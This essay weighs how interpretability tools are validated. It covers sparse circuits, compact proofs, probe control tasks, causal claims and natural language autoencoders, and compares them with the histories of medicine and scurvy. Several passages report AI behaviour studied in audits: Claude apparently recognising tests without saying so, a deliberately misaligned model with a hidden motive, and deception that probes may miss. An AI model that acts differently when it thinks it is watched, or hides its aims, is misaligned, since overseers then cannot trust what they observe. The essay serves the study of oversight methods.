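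They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. It replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with that component's average over the training data. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits passed both tests.

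The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another identifies their type. An attention head later in the model uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second neuron, so the model can predict a matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far. A high average indicates a nested list. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. One opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so the model can distinguish a flat list from a nested one. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so we would expect the model to misclassify a long nested list as flat.

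When the researchers tried long lists, the full model did make this mistake. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. Similarly capable dense models failed on long lists too, although nobody had derived the circuit from them. This is the kind of benefit to expect if Gao's argument is right, because explaining a success led the researchers to a failure they had not yet observed.

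The result is still a long way from a safety tool. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match frontier models. The researchers have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

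Researchers also have to train new models to use the method, whereas developers need to understand the models they already have. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. They changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a narrow behaviour, such as deception or refusal, in a larger model.

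Removing weights from a finished model is not an easy alternative. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning an image model made its weights more modular. However, the circuits for recognising different classes of image took up no smaller a share of the remaining weights, and nothing else about the computation became simpler.

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) questions whether the circuits themselves are faithful to the model. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The algorithm that searched for a circuit used only sentences in which the two names had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can get the right answer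 either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet the algorithm, which found a circuit with a low enough loss in 77 of 100 runs, often found one that followed the second rule and failed on same-gender sentences. It even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which a male name had to be followed by "is" and a female name by "when".

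The algorithm can do this because it chooses what to remove, and it may remove components whose effects happen to cancel. That would leave a circuit that gives the right answers by a route the model never used. Drori attributes the problem to the algorithm and does not conclude that sparse training is flawed. The problem may also be less severe in OpenAI's work, because OpenAI replaced removed activations with averages, while Drori set them to zero. As a remedy, one reader proposed letting an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the most damaging choice.

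### Proofs and formal explanations

A mathematical proof makes this kind of accident less likely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. They turned explanations of how the models worked into proofs that the models' accuracy was at least a certain value.

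Running such a model on every input proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs grows quickly. Four numbers that can each take 64 values have about 16.8 million combinations. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the model works, for example that it attends most to larger numbers. If this explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof will guarantee much less accuracy than the model has. The length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees therefore together measure how good the explanation is.

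Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. If an explanation is off by up to 0.1 at each of ten steps, a proof must allow for a total error of 1, even though errors of that size with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3. In a large model with many more steps, the guarantee could easily become worthless.

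The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to define formal explanations that do not need to be proofs. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose looking for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, then return a best guess of its value. The algorithm would assume that things are unrelated unless given an argument that they are related.

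Suppose a model produces a harmful output only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. Without further argument, we would treat the neurons as independent and estimate the rate of harmful outputs as 1 percent of 1 percent, or one input in 10,000. If somebody points out that both neurons respond to the same earlier feature, the estimate could rise to as much as one in 100. On this view, an explanation of the model's behaviour is a set of arguments that accounts for how often the behaviour occurs. The estimate can be wrong, and a new argument can correct it.

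Such an explanation could be useful without people understanding it. A computer could search for an explanation of why a model behaves well during training, then flag any new input on which the model's good behaviour seems to have a different cause. This might detect a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons, even if nobody could describe those reasons.

So far, the center has produced definitions, worked examples and partial methods, but no general estimator for neural networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often small transformers produce very unlikely outputs. Extrapolating from the models' activations worked better than ordinary random sampling, but sampling that concentrated on inputs likely to produce the output worked better still. In January 2026 the center released AlgZoo,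 a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted.

### Could something be hidden elsewhere?

A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether full understanding is possible at all, since nobody could hold every detail of an advanced AI system in mind. The commenter argues that even a more modest aim, being able to answer any particular question about the system given plenty of time, would require all that detail if the answers had to be certain. A person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

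Researchers might settle for explanations that make an answer more reliable without making it certain. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this but cites two obstacles. When researchers ablate (disable) one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate (self-repair). Some attention heads also work against the model's eventual answer. Both can make ablation results misleading. The commenter also asks why research with this more modest aim should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda has come to a similar view and considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead.

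The objection shows that explanation cannot provide certainty, but most supporters of explanation do not claim that it can. Gao calls full understanding a big bet that may prove impossible, and says only that a method is more likely to keep working the better people understand it. Kästner and Crook make a similar concession by accepting explanations that stop well above the level of individual parameters. The commenter wants the ambitious research to continue and thinks that much of it is more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

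Explaining why a probe detects a particular kind of deception is a much smaller task than showing that a model has no hidden aim. For the first, developers need to trace only what feeds into the probe, while for the second they would need to rule out hidden structure everywhere. But explaining the probe would still leave them not knowing whether the model can deceive by another route. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that encode deception, which suggests that there may be many such routes.

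### An explanation that researchers revised twice

Explanations can also be wrong after passing serious tests. One example comes from small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group called S5. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and has to predict the single shuffle equivalent to doing *b* and then *a*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does this with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, written *ρ(a)*, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle:

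ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them in its middle layer. It then compares the product with each possible answer *c* using the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace of *ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)* is highest when *c* is the right answer.

The evidence for the theory looked strong. Two patterns it predicted accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only those patterns, the network's loss on test data fell by 70 percent. Removing the parts that were essential according to the theory destroyed performance, while removing the supposed noise did no harm and often helped.

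Stander and colleagues explained the same kind of network differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They found that neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move a card from position 2 to position 5. A neuron could detect whether the combined shuffle does this by comparing the position where *b* sends the card in position 2 with the position from which *a* moves a card to 5. If the two positions match, the neuron's two inputs cancel. With enough such neurons, the network can work out the whole shuffle without multiplying matrices.

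Chughtai and colleagues' main tests could not distinguish these accounts. Functions that depend only on cosets like these are combinations of the same mathematical patterns that the matrix theory predicts, so the patterns would appear in the network's output whichever account is correct, and removing them would do the same damage.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues revised the explanation again in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They found that the network's weights are built from finite sets of vectors that the group's matrices only rearrange. This accounts for both the matrix patterns and the cosets, so their explanation includes much of the earlier two. They also used it to construct a compact proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For S5, the proof ran about three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy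 for 45 percent of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

Supporters of requiring explanations can reply that this is how a science should progress. Each revision kept what was right in the previous account, and a stricter test exposed what was missing. Testing performance alone would not have revealed any problem, because the networks gave the right answers throughout.

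But a safety decision based on the 2023 explanation would have relied on a mistaken account of the network's central step. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, mathematicians already understood its structure, and several teams studied the same networks. Researchers who explain how a language model represents deception have none of these advantages. An explanation that has passed only ablation tests therefore deserves limited trust, especially for inputs where nobody has checked its predictions.

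## The case for stricter validation rather than deeper theory

The matrix theory of the card-shuffling networks passed its tests because they could not distinguish it from its main rival. Supporters of stricter validation think that many problems with interpretability tools are of this kind, and that ordinary measurement practices can fix them. They think researchers should try a tool on a system where there is nothing to find, estimate its errors, and run experiments whose outcome would differ if another explanation were true.

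### Plausible results from untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations.

The error was statistical. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the researchers tested each one separately. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond. Researchers can correct for this by allowing a smaller chance of a false alarm in each test as the number of tests grows. With 10,000 tests, allowing 0.0005 percent per test keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent.

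The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones, so that it has learned nothing. Even so, some of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper cites similar findings for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches.

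The correlations repeat the mistake illustrated by the dead salmon study, failing to correct for multiple comparisons, and would probably disappear after correction. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so a word like "awful" still leaves a trace in the activations. A probe that beats guessing is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to represent sentiment.

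A fairer test compares the trained network with many random copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on the small model Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent, while trained layers did better than random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. Training the layers had added some geographic information,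 but much of what the probes detected was already in the token vectors.

If a tool also works on a random network, how much that matters depends on what the tool is claimed to do. A filter for abusive messages is still just as useful. But a deception probe that works equally well on a random network is probably detecting the wording of the transcript, which a text classifier could do with less compute. Such a probe would be little help against a model that lies in ordinary language.

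### Two explanations that fit the same observations

*Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate. They should state which behaviour they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they measure fit. They should then report the uncertainty and any rival explanations they have not ruled out.

Margins of error don't help if several explanations fit equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence can single it out. The paper illustrates this with a network that receives one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test whether *A* is the circuit responsible, researchers ablate *B* by setting it to 0. The output is still right, so *A* passes, but *B* also passes when *A* is ablated instead.

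| Input and intervention | Real output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions on *A* and *B*, all three explanations (*A* alone, *B* alone, or both) fit perfectly, however much data the researchers collect. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally simple. The two interventions rule out both single-node explanations, leaving only the one that includes both nodes.

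If the output were a lie, developers who thought only *A* mattered might delete *A*, and the network would still produce the lie through *B*.

Extra experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. The right experiments are obvious in this example, but in a large network the alternative routes may depend on context, and finding interventions that separate them is an open problem. Until someone solves it, the paper advises researchers to report the whole set, for instance by writing that either route is sufficient.

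Some philosophers doubt that a network has one correct explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can divide a network into parts in several legitimate ways, as biologists study both organs and cells, and that the best choice depends on their purpose. This view is compatible with the statistical proposal, because once researchers have fixed the purpose, there is a fact about which explanation best predicts the network's behaviour.

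### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check of this kind for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that used activations from ELMo, another early language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. They worried that a powerful probe might memorise which label goes with which word, in which case its accuracy would reveal little about ELMo.

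They therefore made up a control task with random answers. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No rule of grammar connects the words to these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

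| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

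A control task is useful only to the extent that it imitates the suspected shortcut. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task in which every word keeps one label is too unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe itself. Its own method scored 74 percent on random labels, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective.

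Current work designs controls around the shortcuts a particular probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a problem. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes score higher than this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for a deception probe could compare honest and dishonest answers that all involve role-play.

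### Matching the claim to the experiment

Even a selective probe supports only a certain kind of claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims using the ladder of causation devised by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of cause and effect. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

The lowest rung is association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers may say that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. The next rung is intervention. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers may claim that effect for the conditions they tested. They may not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attacks. The top rung is counterfactual and concerns a single case, such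 as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it actually obeyed.

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the evidence supported. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects careless wording as well as mistaken conclusions.

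By this standard, the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the middle rung, because it showed that subtracting certain vectors changed the rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios tested. Developers want to know whether the model would have behaved as well in the same scenario if it had believed the situation was real, which is a counterfactual question. They can rerun the same prompt with different activations, but to answer that question they would also have to know that the vector changes that belief and nothing else relevant.

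Joshi and colleagues use the same reasoning against the pragmatic view. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would solve the proxy task but fail at the real goal. For instance, a benchmark has to include unadmitted lies to expose the lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions. The DeepMind team also calls for better-chosen tests, so the two camps are closer in practice than their arguments suggest.

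### A test case: natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation and another rebuilds it from the words, are a hard case for any view that relies on validation. The main training rewards a small squared distance between the activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*, whether or not the description is true:

‖h − ĥ‖²

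In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved. They now start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text, and they penalise later departures from that style. The fluent English, and perhaps some of the content, therefore comes from another model's guesses. Reconstructions capture 30 to 40 percent of the variation in activations after this initial training and 60 to 80 percent after the main training.

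Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what the activations should contain. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. To test whether the two copies were using a private code, the researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only a little worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

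The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to be used to verify any single claim.

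In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in descriptions of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations by altering one detail at a time. The activations could be reconstructed well from the descriptions, but only about 2 percent of the 1,517 details tested made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The real share is probably higher, because a similar test succeeded only 28 percent of the time in detecting a topic known to be present.

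In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructing copy to compare descriptions. The copy ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives differed from the right description by one false claim, the copy ranked the right one higher only 60.2 percent of the time across 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

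A description can therefore identify an activation almost perfectly and still be wrong about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is itself a flawed criterion, because it tests whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation, not whether the description is true.

Tests with known answers can show where this flaw matters. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about things it does not report reliably, such as when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But longer training made the descriptions less informative about the period, and about the methods the model used to solve maths problems, even though reconstruction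 continued to improve. Developers who watched only the reconstruction score would have kept training a tool that was getting worse at these tasks. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, with little downside except lower sensitivity to concepts that the researchers injected. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

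### Independent checks in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Because single claims are unreliable, Anthropic uses the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and tests them by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that it was the user's native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This is unusually good confirmation, because the training data exist independently of any interpretability tool. To prove that the examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to retrain the model without them.

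In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and it outweighed the tool's result. Attribution graphs are imperfect too, but the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is still evidence that the descriptions were right.

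The researchers also edited descriptions, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the description to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time. This supports the middle-rung claim that the edited content can influence the output. Successful case studies like these don't show how often the descriptions mislead investigators.

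Claude may recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this in 16 percent of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe directly what Claude believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested three predictions: that the signs would be more common in tests than in real use, that steering towards or away from awareness would raise or lower them, and that more realistic prompts would reduce them. The results broadly fitted all three, although some of the differences for realistic prompts were within the noise.

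Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that registers only artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by including real conversations flagged for harmful content, which can look like safety tests. These conversations also showed few signs of awareness. The evidence supports the claim that something in Claude distinguishes tests from real use, but these experiments don't settle whether it is a belief about being tested.

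The percentages also need care. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description showed awareness. If each description had a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would cause 22 percent of transcripts to be counted. The low rate in real use shows that false alarms are much rarer than that in ordinary conversations, though they could be more common on text that resembles a benchmark. The method also misses cases. On a blackmail test, Claude openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged.

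Anthropic's benchmark used a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. AI agents with no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and in under 3 percent without it. The result depended on the layer, since tools trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor who finds nothing at one layer has therefore learned little about the others.

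*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that natural language autoencoders and similar tools did not improve predictions of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone. The descriptions these tools produce can help investigators notice what a model represents, but they rarely explain why it acted. When an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the claims tested.

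### Does validation cover only the conditions tested?

People who want to explain why these tools work can object that every check described so far shows only that a tool worked in the cases checked. This objection applies to natural language autoencoders. Researchers can mark claims about a text as true or false, but they have no known answers for checking claims about a model's intentions, which are the claims that matter most for oversight. Denamganaï acknowledges that the experiment with single false claims covers only the easiest case.

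Joshi and colleagues reply that analyzing identifiability also indicates when a result should generalize. Suppose a method can separate sentiment from topic only if the two vary independently in its training data. Developers can then check whether they do, and if not, should expect the method to mix them up. This gives some warning of failure without explaining the whole mechanism. Explanations of mechanisms also need such checks, as the three successive accounts of the card-shuffling networks showed.

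The reply makes validation depend on a modest amount of theory. Hewitt and Liang had to suspect memorisation before they could design a control for it, and researchers can control for position only once they realise it might matter. Comparison with random networks requires less foresight, because it exposes any success that doesn't depend on training, whatever the shortcut. But it can't expose shortcuts that the model learned. A probe that is meant to detect deception but actually detects role-play could easily pass, since a trained model probably represents role-play much better than a random one.

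## How medicine and measurement have treated methods nobody could explain

Doctors and scientists relied on drugs and instruments for centuries before anyone could explain why they worked. Philosophers have used this history to debate whether a track record alone can justify trust.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI systems that diagnose disease or predict how patients will fare. He opposes a general rule that such systems must be explainable, arguing that patients suffer if hospitals give up accuracy to satisfy it. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

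Theories of why a treatment should work have often been poor guides to whether it does. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Drugs are usually developed because of a theory of the disease, yet roughly nine in ten that enter development never win approval.

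London recommends this approach only for some fields. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear its load because they know most of the relevant causes. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation. Interpretability is closer to medicine than to structural engineering, since the linear representation hypothesis still has little support beyond the tools' own success.

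A system that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used it to decide who could do without intensive care would have put asthmatics in danger. London concludes that regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and that hospitals should keep auditing it. By the same rule, validating a deception probe for triage does not justify using it to certify that a model is honest.

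Aspirin and lithium are examples selected because they worked. Doctors also bled patients for centuries because many seemed to recover afterwards. Controlled comparisons exposed such mistakes, so the history of medicine supports relying on good trials much more than on experience in general. How much people delegate to an unexplained AI system matters too. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

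### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard in 2007. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation between cause and effect and a mechanism that could account for it. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. People who carry lighters get more lung cancer, but only because smokers carry lighters, and the lack of a plausible mechanism is a clue that the lighter is harmless. A real mechanism may also have no overall effect if another one cancels it.

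Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, disagree in practice about whether they must identify a mechanism before inferring a cause. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), the philosopher Alex Broadbent describes two opposing attitudes. On the "mechanistic stance", a causal inference is justified only if somebody has identified the mechanism. On the "black box stance", epidemiologists should infer causes from their data even without one. Some critics of Russo and Williamson take a middle position: researchers need either statistical evidence or evidence of a mechanism, but not always both.

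Randomised trials are the critics' best argument. If researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, other influences on the outcome should be spread about evenly between the groups. A large difference in outcomes is then good evidence that the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. Defenders of the thesis can reply that such a trial is indirect evidence that some mechanism exists. But if indirect evidence is enough, a tool that nobody can explain may also meet the requirement.

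Steering experiments have the same advantage as randomised trials, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the steering vector. A probe's accuracy is only a correlation, so there is more reason to ask for a mechanism. Evidence that the model uses what the probe detects would make it less likely that the probe has found a mere correlate, in the way that carrying a lighter correlates with lung cancer without causing it.

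### Heart drugs with a plausible mechanism

After a heart attack, many patients have premature heartbeats, and those with frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to expect that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

The part of the trial that tested these two drugs enrolled 1,498 patients. The researchers assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress their premature beats. By that proxy, the treatment already worked in everyone who went on to receive it. But the researchers stopped this part of the trial early because too many of the treated patients were dying. According to the summary of the final results in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of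 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent with the drugs and 3.5 percent with a placebo. At the placebo rate, about 37 fewer of the treated patients would have died.

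Frequent premature beats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But by Russo and Williamson's standard, the claim that the drugs would reduce deaths was never established, because doctors had a mechanism but no evidence that patients on the drugs survived longer. The trial therefore counts against relying on a plausible mechanism alone, but it does not refute the view that both kinds of evidence are needed.

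The trial detected the extra deaths without explaining them, and its final report still listed the mechanism as unknown. This made it hard to tell how far the result applied, just as it is hard to generalise from an unexplained success. The researchers could not infer whether a third drug, moricizine, was also dangerous. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they had to test it separately, in a revised trial meant to enrol patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems. Doctors also had to decide what the result implied for patients unlike those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied it too broadly, to people with many other heart conditions, without direct evidence.

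### The scurvy remedy that stopped working

Scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C, once crippled navies on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sick sailors different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The British Navy did not make lemon juice a standard ration until 1795. According to the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical trials, the delay was less foolish than it looks, partly because Lind also proposed a concentrate made by heating the juice. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, so later observers who tried the concentrate saw no benefit.

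Lemon juice then largely rid the Navy of scurvy, although the doctors who prescribed it were wrong about why it worked. Many believed the acid was responsible. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter reported, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, that citric acid crystals had cured the disease as effectively as the freshest fruit. Citric acid does not cure scurvy, so Trotter's patients must have recovered for another reason, perhaps because they also had fresh food.

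According to the BBC's *James Lind*, the same belief that lemons worked through their acidity led the Admiralty to try cheaper Caribbean limes as a substitute in the 1860s. The change was easy to overlook because people already called lemon juice "lime juice."

In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Harriette Chick and colleagues explained why lemon juice had protected sailors from scurvy better than lime juice. They found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a daily dose of fresh lime juice, then recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. Arctic expeditions had followed the same pattern. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed almost free of scurvy through two years of hardship. The crews of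 the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which sailed in 1875 with lime juice, suffered badly from it by the end of their first winter.

The weakness of the new ration had been easy to miss because scurvy takes four to eight months on a poor diet to appear, and voyages were getting shorter while food was improving. On most ships, the juice could have been worthless without anyone falling ill. When a danger is rare, a safeguard against it can fail to work without anyone noticing until the danger returns.

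When lime juice failed, some doctors began to doubt that citrus had ever worked. *The Lime-Juice Ration*, a medical article from May 1900, asked whether the daily dose was "a mere fetich". It described experiments by Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley, who believed that tainted food caused scurvy. Monkeys that ate meat from freshly opened tins stayed well, while those given meat from tins left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. A daily apple or banana made the illness milder but did not prevent it. The explorers Nansen and Johansen had escaped scurvy without lime juice while living on fresh walrus and bear meat. Fresh meat protects people because it contains some vitamin C, but Jackson and Harley took the explorers' good health as support for their mistaken theory about tainted food.

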